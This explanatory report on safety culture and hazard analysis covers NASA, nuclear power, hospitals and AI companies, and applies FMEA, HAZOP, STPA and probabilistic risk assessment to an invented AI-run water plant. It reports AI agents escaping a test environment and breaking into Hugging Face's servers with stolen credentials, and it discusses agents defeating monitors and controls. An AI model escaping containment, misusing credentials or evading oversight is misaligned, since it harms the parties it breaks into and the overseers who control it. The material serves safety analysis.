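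Another weakness of the high-reliability research is that the researchers chose organisations with good records and did not compare them systematically with similar ones that had bad records. If careless airlines also hold frequent safety meetings, for example, the meetings are not what makes careful airlines safe. Roberts later pointed out in *Organizing for Reliability* that her group had studied units of larger organisations, which may not represent the whole. We can learn little about an aircraft carrier's stores department by studying its flight deck. She also retells a story about a gun drill in which one soldier's role puzzled everybody until a First World War veteran explained that the soldier's job had been to hold the horses. High-reliability organisations probably have obsolete rituals too, and an outsider who copies everything will copy those as well.

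Organisations can also lose their safety habits. In February 2001 the nuclear submarine USS Greeneville surfaced under a Japanese training ship off Hawaii and sank it, killing nine people. Two of the submarine's specialists did not question their captain, although their jobs required it. APSF (2003), the newsletter of an American patient-safety foundation, argues that the crew's reliability collapsed within hours. A 2024 study, *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World*, found a gap between theory and practice even in air traffic control, one of the original three cases.

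### How NASA learned to accept damage

The two Space Shuttle disasters are the best-documented examples of an organisation losing its caution. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs because they have not yet led to disaster. Hot gas was not supposed to reach the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, but after the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had eroded one. They calculated that a seal could lose more rubber than that and still hold, and the shuttle kept flying. Later flights caused worse damage, and each time the engineers expanded what they considered normal.

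On the night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. Vaughan found that most of those involved had followed the rules, so stricter obedience to the same rules would not have saved the crew.

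Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. The shuttle disintegrated on its return, again killing seven. The design requirements allowed no foam damage, but according to slides on the accident in a Department of Energy archive, 82% of missions had confirmed damage from foam or debris. After 111 safe landings, managers regarded such damage as a repair job. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit but did not get them. The managers in effect wanted proof that the shuttle was unsafe, although before a launch engineers had been expected to prove that it was safe.

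NASA had tried to reform itself between the two accidents. The commission that investigated Challenger asked for an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA opened an office within months but never gave its head that authority. Safety staff at the space centres still got most of their money from the programmes they were supposed to check. Congressional auditors criticised this funding arrangement in 1990, but NASA didn't change it.

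Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld, in *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, describe how one safeguard weakened. In 1981 NASA set up a panel of safety specialists to review new hazards on the shuttle. The shuttle programme asked to send a few advisers, who after some years became members. By 2000 they outnumbered the safety engineers and one of them chaired the panel, against NASA's rules. By then the panel could review only unfamiliar problems, which excluded foam because it was a familiar one. Meanwhile the shuttle budget had lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. NASA tracked 4,222 items whose failure could destroy a shuttle, and had waived its requirements for 3,222 critical items. More than a third of those waivers had gone unreviewed for ten years.

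### Whether NASA could have copied the navy

The Columbia investigators cited Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE as models. In their view, both keep the people who set technical requirements independent of the managers responsible for cost and schedule, and the Navy rarely waives a requirement. They wanted NASA to create a similar technical authority. Their description fits SUBSAFE better than Naval Reactors, whose director is responsible for delivering reactors as well as for their safety.

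The investigators' third model, the Aerospace Corporation, is an independent non-profit that checks the Air Force's rockets before launch. The investigators reported that 2.9% of the launches it checked failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches. This is one of the few numerical comparisons in the debate. However, independent checking may explain only part of the gap, because military and commercial customers used different rockets, some much newer than others.

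Bell (2005), in *Nuclear Safety And Space Safety*, replied that the navy had never been a possible model for the shuttle. Bell, a retired space scientist, argued that Rickover had ample money, firm support in Congress and the power to dismiss people, while NASA's managers had none of these. He added that Rickover had picked a sound technology, whereas the shuttle's design contained a conflict that better management could not remove. The shuttle was meant to be both a re-entry capsule, which should be blunt with an unbroken heat shield, and an airliner, which needs thin wings, windows and wheel doors.

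Bell's most interesting argument is that public reaction to accidents gave Rickover and NASA different incentives. Rickover believed that a single serious reactor accident would end the nuclear navy. NASA's budget rose for a while after each shuttle disaster, and its managers had more to fear from precautions that would ground the fleet than from an accident. Bell wrote as a critic of the shuttle and exaggerated in places, such as on Rickover's funding, which was not unlimited. But the difference in incentives is real, and it fits Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld's view that trying to change a culture without changing its surroundings will fail. Bell still thought an approach like Rickover's might work on a new spacecraft with a sounder design.

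NASA made many of the recommended changes, and the shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing a crew before it retired in 2011. This is only weak evidence that the changes worked. Two of the previous 113 flights had ended in the loss of the crew, and at that rate, the chance of completing 22 flights safely would have been about two in three.

### Civil nuclear power after Three Mile Island

American nuclear power companies had incentives much closer to Rickover's. The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 nearly bankrupted the plant's owner, and another accident might have closed every nuclear plant in the country. By December the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's plants. Its first president was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral and the first captain of USS Nautilus, and many of his staff were also navy veterans.

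INPO's teams include engineers on loan from other companies. They visit each plant every two years or so, watch people at work and give the plant a grade. The public never sees the grades, but the heads of all the companies do, and a poor grade can raise the plant's insurance premium. In his 1994 history of the institute, Joseph Rees called the companies "hostages of each other", because a chief executive who ran a sloppy plant had to face other chief executives whose own businesses depended on how it was run.

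The plants did run better. In 1980 they produced about 56% of the electricity they could have made at full power all year, and in 2000 about 88%. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from several a year at a typical reactor to less than one. No American power reactor has had a meltdown since the accident. INPO was not responsible for all of this improvement, because the government also demanded better training and control rooms after the accident, and in the 1990s changes in electricity markets made it more profitable to keep plants running.

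A plant with high output can also have undetected safety problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure. The damage had developed over several years despite inspections, and the regulator had given the owner about six extra weeks to carry out the inspection that found it. Even so, this is the most convincing of the attempts to copy safety practices. People as well as procedures moved into an industry with similar reactors, and the companies had a strong financial reason to maintain the practices.

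### Hospitals

Hospitals have tried the ideas more often than anyone else and have measured the results better. In Michigan, Peter Pronovost and colleagues asked 103 intensive care units to follow a short list of precautions when inserting a tube into a large vein, and nurses could stop a doctor who skipped one. In 2006 they reported that the average rate of bloodstream infections had fallen from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of tube use within 18 months. Infections also fell during a similar programme in England, but units still waiting to join improved too, which suggests that much of the change there probably had other causes.

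Surgical checklists have a similar history. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world, the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when the hospitals introduced a checklist. When 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted checklists, largely because the government required them to report on their use, the rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. The checklists were much the same in both cases. But a surgical team can tick every box without stopping to talk, and the Ontario figures don't measure how seriously each team took the checklist.

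Some hospitals tried to make the whole organisation highly reliable. One hospital group in Iowa reported that its serious safety events had fallen to zero within about nine years. It counted only harm that followed a departure from the accepted standard of care, so the result depends partly on how staff classified each case. Researchers who used a broader measure to examine patient records from ten hospitals in North Carolina found about 25 cases of harm per 100 admissions, with no clear improvement between 2002 and 2007, although the state had been unusually active in patient safety. Hospitals seem able to copy a precaution against a specific, countable harm if staff accept it, but there is much less evidence that they can copy high reliability as a whole.

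### Dissent, incentives and deadlines in AI companies

Congressional auditors could read Naval Reactors' original fault reports, but outsiders learn about safety culture in AI companies mostly from former employees, journalists and the companies' own statements. People who leave in protest are not a fair sample of the staff, and companies have reasons to present themselves well.

The best-known complaint is about deadlines. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests on its newest models from months to days. The company replied that automation had made its tests faster. Both accounts could be true, and the length of a test is a poor measure of how well it detects problems.

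Financial incentives push in the same direction. Anthropic's founders built the company around the fear that AI could end humanity. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a public company worth $1 trillion that is losing some of the allies who helped create it. Shareholders do not necessarily make a company careless, since an accident would cost them money too. But no AI company is in the position of Naval Reactors' laboratories, which receive a fixed fee and have no competitor about to release a better reactor.

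The record on dissent is mixed. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it. Since January 2026, a Californian law has barred large AI developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Some researchers prefer to leave before speaking out. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could become too powerful for people to control. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), he was due to testify the next month before city councillors who were considering new AI safeguards.

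The most disputed case began in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

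ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) adds the reasons two of them say they were given. Korbak says managers told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She replies that the company had given her access for recruitment, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about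 a new model to the press and worried that colleagues would now be afraid to speak.

OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not published the details, so an outsider cannot tell who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who misuse confidential information, but how it does so affects everyone who stays. If staff do not know which conversation with an outside investigator went too far, they are safest saying less to the next investigator. On an aircraft carrier, by contrast, every sailor knows that they will not be punished for stopping a flight by mistake.

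Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, think that AI companies already show many of the conditions that preceded earlier disasters, including constant haste, hostility to bad news and safety reviewers without a veto. They support this with examples rather than measurements, such as a conference room at Meta that a senior executive named "Only Good News". More usefully, they warn managers against treating a safety culture as something to install, like an operating system. For instance, appointing an official critic may achieve little, because experiments on group decisions have found that a devil's advocate has little effect when colleagues know that the dissent is only a role. Kroll and colleagues argue that a critic also needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. By 2000, NASA's review panel still met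 but had lost most of these.

An assessor can check for such conditions more easily than for a culture. The assessor can ask who has the power to delay a release and whether anyone has ever used it, who pays the people who run the safety tests, and what happened to the last employee who raised a serious objection. Answers backed by names, dates and documents are better evidence than a description of the company's values.

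Dietterich argues that organisations should not deploy AI where the people around it cannot work reliably, and gives the example of police using face recognition in South Wales. At 15 public events, the system correctly identified 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms. Officers in a control room could check each alarm before acting on it, but Dietterich could not imagine how to organise the work so that an officer with a body camera could do the same while facing someone who might be armed.

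## Finding what can go wrong

Hazard identification is the first technical step in a risk assessment, and any hazard missed here will be missing from the later steps. Safety engineers therefore follow a procedure in which they define the system, list the losses they want to prevent, and then search for ways the system could cause them.

### An invented water plant

Suppose a water utility is considering letting an AI agent adjust the chlorine dose at one of its treatment plants. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions.

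The plant kills microbes in river water by adding chlorine as a sodium hypochlorite solution. With too little chlorine the water can spread disease, and with far too much it can make people ill. The right dose depends on how much water is flowing and how dirty the river is, so operators adjust it several times a day. The agent would take over that job.

The engineers propose three barriers against an overdose. A hard limit caps the pump's rate, whatever the agent orders. An operator in the control room hears an alarm if the treated water contains too much chlorine, and can switch the agent off. Further downstream, a second chlorine sensor triggers a shut-off valve before the water reaches the town. In theory, all three would have to fail before anyone drank the overdosed water.

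### Drawing the boundary and listing the losses

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) covers one method, but its advice on these opening steps suits any of them. It recommends drawing the system boundary around the parts that the designers can at least partly control. The engineers of a nuclear plant, for instance, can control the release of radioactive material but not the wind that carries it towards a city, so the release is the hazard to work on.

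At the water plant, the boundary should include the pump, the sensors, the valve, the agent, the operator and the computers that connect them. The river is outside the boundary, though the plant has to cope with whatever the river brings. If the engineers drew the boundary around the agent alone, they would test its decisions but not the alarm.

Next, the people with a stake in the plant list the losses they will not accept, which might be illness among customers, injury to staff, interrupted supply and damage to the river. They leave out causes such as "operator error", because naming a cause this early narrows the search. The engineers then describe the hazards, which are states of the plant that could lead to each loss. The main ones are water leaving the plant with too much chlorine, water leaving with too little, and no water leaving at all.

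Leveson and Thomas suggest starting with no more than seven to ten hazards and describing them without the word "unsafe", since "the plant is in an unsafe state" doesn't specify what an engineer should prevent. Engineers then rewrite each hazard as a requirement that it not happen, such as "water must not leave the plant with more than the permitted level of chlorine".

### Part by part: failure mode and effects analysis

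The US military developed failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in the late 1940s. For each part of the system, the analyst asks how it could fail, what would cause the failure, what would happen next and who would notice. Primatech's *Process Hazard Analysis* lists typical ways equipment can fail, such as open, closed, on, off or leaking. At the water plant, the pump could stick on, the valve could stick open, and slime could build up on a sensor and make it read low.

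Many teams also rate each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the ratings. The resulting score helps them decide what to repair first, but very different dangers can get the same score, as the water heater's scald and explosion did.

FMEA is thorough about single failures in equipment whose weaknesses are well known, and maintenance staff can use the results directly. It is weaker on combinations of failures, because the analyst considers one part at a time. It can also lead to the wrong remedy. The *STPA Handbook* describes an aircraft simulator whose brake pedals kept breaking, although the pedals in the real aircraft did not. An analyst working part by part would probably have ordered stronger pedals. But the pedals broke because the simulator's software left out the slight dip of an aircraft's nose as it stops. Pilots who did not feel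 the dip kept pressing harder and longer than they needed to.

### Flow by flow: HAZOP

In a HAZOP, the method that grew out of Ken Gee's work at ICI, the team starts from flows instead of parts. People with different jobs go through the plant's drawings one section at a time and agree on what each section is meant to do. They then look for deviations by combining guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than" with quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature. For each plausible deviation, they record the causes, the consequences, the existing protection and any further action needed.

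"More chlorine" gives the obvious overdose. Applying "less" to the river water reveals another way to overdose, which the engineers had missed. The concentration depends on the ratio of chlorine to water, and at night the town might use only a quarter as much water as at midday. A pump still running at its midday rate would then give four times the intended concentration, and a fixed limit set high enough for midday would allow it. The team therefore asks for a limit that falls with the flow of water, using a meter wired directly to the pump.

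"Reverse" covers the possibility that pressurised water runs back into the chlorine tank when the pump stops. "Other than" covers a delivery of the wrong chemical. This happened in 2016 at a factory in Atchison, Kansas, where a driver's load of sulphuric acid went into a tank of sodium hypochlorite. The mixture gave off a cloud of toxic gas, and more than 140 people sought medical attention.

A HAZOP team compares the plant with the designers' intentions, so it can miss cases where the intentions themselves are wrong. Because the team works section by section, it can also easily overlook interactions between distant parts of the plant. A full study takes a lot of specialists' time. Teams can apply the guide words to data as well as liquids ("less" could mean a reading that is too low), but they have to think of doing so.

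### Command by command: STPA

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents in which every part works as designed, like the one at the English chemical reactor. Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, describe a spacecraft whose software was supposed to cut the engines when sensors in the landing legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave false signals as the legs unfolded, but nobody had put this in the software's requirements. The program registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

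An STPA analyst begins by drawing a diagram of who commands whom. Controllers, which may be people, computers or organisations, go above the things they control. Arrows pointing down are commands, and arrows pointing up are feedback. The analyst doesn't assume that commands are followed or that feedback is accurate. Each controller acts on a model of the process below it, and feedback keeps that model up to date. If the model is wrong, a controller that is working perfectly can still give a dangerous command.

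At the water plant, the operator oversees the agent and can switch it off. The agent sets the pump's rate. A small program, the shut-off logic, opens and closes the valve. Both chlorine sensors send their readings to the plant's database. Such sensors drift, so the agent also corrects the readings and writes the corrected figures back to the database. The engineers added this feature for convenience, and nobody thought of it as part of the safety design.

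The analyst then takes each command and asks what happens if it is missing, wrong, mistimed, or held too long or stopped too soon. For three of the plant's commands, the answers might be these:

| | Agent sets the dose | Shut-off logic closes the valve | Operator switches the agent off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The dose stays low when the river turns muddy | The valve stays open although the chlorine is too high | The agent stays on during an overdose |
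| Wrong | The dose rises when there is already too much chlorine | The valve closes on good water and the town loses its supply | The agent goes off when nobody is free to set the dose by hand |
| Mistimed | The dose falls long after the flow has dropped for the night | The valve closes after the bad water has passed | The operator acts after the water has reached the town |
| Held too long or stopped too soon | The extra dose continues after the river clears | The valve reopens before anyone has flushed the pipes | The agent comes back on before anyone has found the fault |

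Leveson and Thomas require analysts to assume the worst case and keep a dangerous command on the list even when a safeguard exists. Otherwise, the engineers might cross out "the valve stays open" because the operator would hear the alarm, and cross out the operator's mistake because the valve would close. They would then be using each safeguard as a reason not to examine the other.

The last step is to ask why each of these things might happen. The valve might stay open because its motor has failed, which an FMEA would also find. But it might stay open because the shut-off logic receives a normal chlorine reading. That reading is the corrected figure the agent wrote to the database. The operator's alarm uses corrected figures too.

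Suppose the river turns cold and the agent wrongly concludes that both sensors are reading too high. It corrects the figures downwards, finds too little chlorine in the corrected data, and raises the dose. The alarm doesn't sound and the valve stays open. This is a common-cause failure, because one mistake has caused the overdose and defeated two of the three barriers. Although nothing has broken, the limit on the pump is the only barrier left.

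The weakness is easy to fix if the engineers find it early. They can wire the downstream sensor straight to the shut-off logic, connect the alarm to the uncorrected readings, and let the agent read these signals but not change them. The operator would still be a weaker barrier than the diagram implies. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, point out that people who supervise automation often come to depend on it, tire of alarms and lose their skills from lack of practice. An operator who has not set a dose by hand for two years may hesitate to switch the agent off.

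A careful FMEA or HAZOP team could have found the same weakness by asking what happens if the database holds a wrong figure. STPA makes the discovery more likely because the analyst has to trace every belief back to its source, but an analyst who left the database off the diagram would still have missed it. Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds of dangerous command "provably complete", but this claim covers only the form a command can take. The analyst can still overlook a command or fail to imagine a situation in which one could do harm.

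### How the methods compare on the same system

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to the same forward collision avoidance system for cars. The two methods gave similar results overall, though FMEA found more component failures and STPA found more software errors. In a controlled experiment, 21 students applied STPA, FMEA and fault trees to train door controls, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system. They derived more kinds of software safety requirements with STPA, but it took them longer. They found the three methods about equally easy to use.

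Two larger cases look better for STPA. According to slides from NTNU, a Norwegian university, two people spent three months applying it to the US missile defence system, which had already been through the standard analyses. They found so many flaws that deployment was delayed by six months. Japan's space agency tried STPA on an unmanned spacecraft and found every hazard in the existing fault tree, and others as well.

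These cases are weaker evidence than they seem. A new team that follows the others will probably find something they missed, whatever method it uses. Hazard counts are also a crude measure, because one analyst may list five hazards where another lists one. The car study and the student experiment are fairer tests, but students are not experienced engineers. The results support using FMEA for hardware, STPA where software and people control the system, and both when an accident would be very serious.

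### STPA on frontier AI

AI developers have been less systematic. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that the leading companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no structured method for finding hazards. He argues that STPA could find causes that these approaches miss, and that it need not be expensive. In a pilot study at Google, two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. If the company had done the analysis at the start, fixing the flaws they found would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This estimate benefits from hindsight because the incidents had already happened.

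*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) gives analysts a set of prompts for finding ways people could lose control of a system that contains AI. The prompts cover the controller's decisions and beliefs, the process it controls, the sensors, the equipment that carries out commands, and delays. They deal with only one simple loop of command and feedback, and leave out systems with several AI agents and systems that modify themselves, which include some of the cases that worry AI researchers most.

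The most detailed application so far concerns an AI agent that writes code inside the company that built it. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to describe a typical company, then analysed it in three ways. They set FMEA aside because it examines parts one at a time, and HAZOP because it needs a process with clearly defined steps and intentions.

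The first step was to read the companies' published safety policies as if they were an engineering design. This revealed about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. For example, the policies named someone who could expand the use of a model before an audit, but nobody who could restrict it. The companies may well have such a person, but an outsider cannot check.

The STPA covered six losses and eight hazards. One of the dangerous commands was a shutdown order issued too late. This can happen without anyone making a wrong decision, because the warning may wait in a queue or the company's approval procedure may take longer than the agent needs to do the damage.

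The third method, functional resonance analysis, examines how ordinary variation in several tasks can combine to cause an accident. Using it, Carlucci and colleagues found a weakness much like the one at the water plant. The same company policies shape the agent's permissions, the developer's habits, code review and alert thresholds. Under pressure to work faster, staff may gradually relax all four, so that a problem missed by one safeguard gets past the others too. The agent also writes the explanation that comes with its code. A human reviewer who reads the explanation first may check whether the code matches it instead of judging the code independently.

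The public documents describe how companies say they work, so none of this proves that the weaknesses exist at any particular company. Carlucci and colleagues did not rank their findings, because ranking them would require data that only the developers have. They also accept that other analysts would have drawn a different diagram and found different hazards. Functional resonance analysis also assumes that everyone is trying to do a good job, so it would not cover an agent that deliberately avoids its monitors.

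### Searching by capability, knowledge, access and impact

An STPA analyst needs a particular deployment to diagram, but a general-purpose model may be used in thousands. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) therefore start from the features of the AI system and trace their effects on society. Their procedure, PRA for AI, ends with estimates of severity and likelihood, but much of it is a search for hazards.

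The assessors work through four categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as making plans. Domain knowledge is what it knows about risky subjects, such as biochemistry. Affordances are what it has access to, such as the internet or a company's files. Impact domains are the people, institutions and parts of nature that it could harm. Each category branches into narrower ones, with example hazards at the lowest level. Assessors add their own.

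For each entry, the assessors imagine the feature at its highest plausible level for this system, hold the other features constant and ask what new harm becomes possible. They then consider harm from competence as well as incompetence. An agent at the water plant might be incompetent and misread a sensor, or it might be so persuasive that the operator ignores a genuine alarm. Ordinary tests are better at catching incompetence, because a tester can compare the output with the right answer. Wisakanto and colleagues expect the larger harms to come from competence.

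The assessors can also examine pairs of features, since a harmless skill may become dangerous when combined with the right access. They do not check every larger combination because the number grows too quickly. Twenty features make 190 pairs but 1,140 groups of three. For these larger combinations, the assessors rely on known threats and their own ideas.

Finally, they trace the path from feature to harm in both directions. At the water plant, they might work forwards from the agent's permission to write to the database and ask what could follow. They would also work backwards from a town drinking over-chlorinated water and ask what must have gone wrong. The valve must have stayed open and the operator must have done nothing, and both failures lead back to the same database.

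The procedure deliberately favours breadth over depth, because Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. It therefore complements STPA, which analyses a narrower system in more depth. However, a thorough assessment needs many specialists and a lot of information that developers may keep secret, and the procedure's ready-made examples can bias assessors towards familiar dangers.

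Nobody has yet shown that assessors find more hazards with PRA for AI than without it. The spreadsheet that guides them was an early version in its first user tests when the paper appeared. Experts who reviewed the procedure liked its structure. Jackson and colleagues call the procedure robust and defensible, but Wisakanto is one of those colleagues.

### How to tell that a search was too narrow

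A list of hazards doesn't show what it leaves out, but an assessor can look for signs that it is incomplete. One sign is that the list includes only malfunctions, and no cases where the system works properly and still does harm. Another is that the analysis excludes people, data or maintenance that the safeguards depend on. Kroll and colleagues warn that designers often assume a system can behave in fewer ways than it really can. The assessor should therefore ask for the assumptions in writing and look for cases where a few of them fail.

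An assessor can also trace a single command through the paperwork. For "close the valve", the assessor should find all four kinds of error considered, a reason for any left blank, and a link from each entry to a hazard and a loss. "The operator would notice" is not a good enough reason for a blank. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a standard format for the scenarios behind each error, partly so that reviewers can see where some are missing.

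Real accidents provide a harder test. The assessor collects incidents from similar systems, keeps them from the team during the search, and then checks how many the team's finished list of hazards would have covered. For an AI developer, the incidents could include the escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. A team that had listed only harmful answers to users would have missed it. This test can't show whether the list covers dangers that have never occurred, and it is difficult to find a team that hasn't already heard about the incidents.

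Comparing two teams' lists of hazards gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both teams have missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking a catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next catch. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20, or 60. The teams have found 50 different hazards, so about ten remain. The true number is probably higher, because some hazards are hard for anyone to find and people with similar training tend to miss the same ones.

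Two copies of one AI model are a poor choice for the two teams, for the same reason. Analysts increasingly use AI to search for hazards. Carlucci and colleagues had a language model suggest some of their scenarios, and caution that this can skew which ones people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools for hazard analysis and identifies several dangers, such as a report being emailed while errors remain unresolved. Someone who tampered with the description of the plant could also steer the whole analysis. An assessor who receives a list made with such a tool should ask which hazards the model suggested, which ones people found without it, and who checked the description against the actual plant.

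## Estimating the probability of an accident

Once a team has a list of hazards, it needs to know how likely each one is to end in harm. Analysts can't use past cases to estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened, so they use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which relies on two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to combine them: an event tree traces what could follow once something has gone wrong, and fault trees supply the failure probabilities of the safety systems in the event tree.

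### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with an initiating event and splits into two branches at each barrier, depending on whether the barrier works. At the invented water plant, the initiating event is a command from the AI agent for a dangerous overdose of chlorine. Suppose this happens 0.5 times a year. The limit on the pump fails 1 time in 100, the operator fails to stop the overdose 1 time in 10, and the downstream sensor fails to shut the valve 1 time in 50. For now, suppose also that the barriers fail independently.

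| Stage | Chance of failure | Overdoses that get past, per year | Roughly once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent orders an overdose | | 0.5 | 2 years |
| Pump limit | 1 in 100 | 0.005 | 200 years |
| Operator | 1 in 10 | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
| Sensor and valve | 1 in 50 | 0.00001 | 100,000 years |

Each yearly figure is the one above it multiplied by the chance that the next barrier fails. By this calculation, the town drinks overdosed water 0.00001 times a year. Staff can use the harmless branches to check the estimates. The pump limit stops 99 out of 100 wrong commands, so the plant should have about one near miss every two years. If staff see one a month, the estimate of 0.5 wrong commands a year is too low, and they learn this long before anyone falls ill.

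A fault tree works backwards from a single failure, such as "the valve stays open although the water has too much chlorine". The analyst writes the possible causes underneath and joins them with gates. An AND gate means that all the causes must occur together, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. For two independent causes, A and B, the rules are:

- P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

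The subtraction in the OR rule avoids counting twice the cases in which both causes occur. It hardly matters when the probabilities are small. Suppose the sensor reads too low 1 time in 100, the valve sticks 1 time in 125, and the shut-off logic crashes 1 time in 500. Any of these leaves the valve open, so the analyst adds the probabilities and gets 0.02, the 1 in 50 in the table, while the exact answer is 0.0199.

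The tree also helps engineers decide where to spend money. If they fit a second valve behind the first, both must stick before the water gets through. The tree shows this as an AND gate with a probability of 1/125 × 1/125, or about 1 in 16,000. But the total probability falls only from 0.02 to 0.012, because the same sensor controls both valves.

### When one cause defeats two barriers

The yearly figure of 0.00001 is far too low, because the barriers at the water plant are not independent. The operator's alarm and the shut-off logic both use chlorine readings that the agent has corrected. Suppose that in 5% of the overdoses that get past the pump limit, a false correction defeats the operator and the sensor together. In the other 95%, they fail separately at the rates in the table. The frequency of harm is then

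0.5 × 1/100 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 1/10 × 1/50) ≈ 0.00026 a year,

or about once in 3,900 years. This is 26 times the earlier figure, although the pump limit, the operator and the sensor are each as reliable as before when the readings are right.

The shared cause now accounts for 96% of the risk, so making the sensor and valve ten times as reliable would reduce the total by only 3%. Separating the readings well enough to cut the shared failures from 5% to 0.5% would reduce it by 87%. The 5% is the hardest number to estimate. A manufacturer can test a thousand sensors on a bench, but the test would not include the plant's database. If the true figure were 1%, the risk would be 6 times the estimate that assumes independent failures, and if it were 10%, the risk would be 51 times that estimate.

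Common-cause failures often have mundane causes. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the material sealing a wall. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables. Because cables for several safety systems ran close together, one reactor lost its emergency cooling, and the operators had to cool it with pumps meant for other jobs. An analyst who multiplied the failure rates of those systems would have considered such a loss almost impossible.

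### The Reactor Safety Study

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study seven months after the fire. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had led the work for three years. His team examined two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and applied the results to a fleet of 100 reactors.

At first the team tried to draw one fault tree for a whole reactor accident, but it grew too large to manage, so they adapted the decision trees used in business into event trees. For each initiating event, such as a broken pipe or a loss of outside power, they drew the possible sequences of safety systems working or failing. They then used fault trees to calculate the probability that each system would fail, with failure rates from nuclear plants and other industries and estimates of human error. They also calculated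 how far the weather would carry any radioactive material and how many people it would reach.

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Most meltdowns would kill few people or none, because the containment building would hold or the wind would be favourable. For 100 reactors together, the study estimated the chance of an accident that quickly killed 1,000 people or more at about one in a million a year. It also found that small leaks, operator errors and losses of power contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a very large pipe, which regulators had focused on most.

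In 1977 the commission asked Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to lead a review. His group reported in September 1978 that the method was a real advance and should be used more widely. But they had little faith in the final numbers, and could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had given an uncertainty of about a factor of five in either direction. Lewis's group thought the study's error margins were in general "greatly understated".

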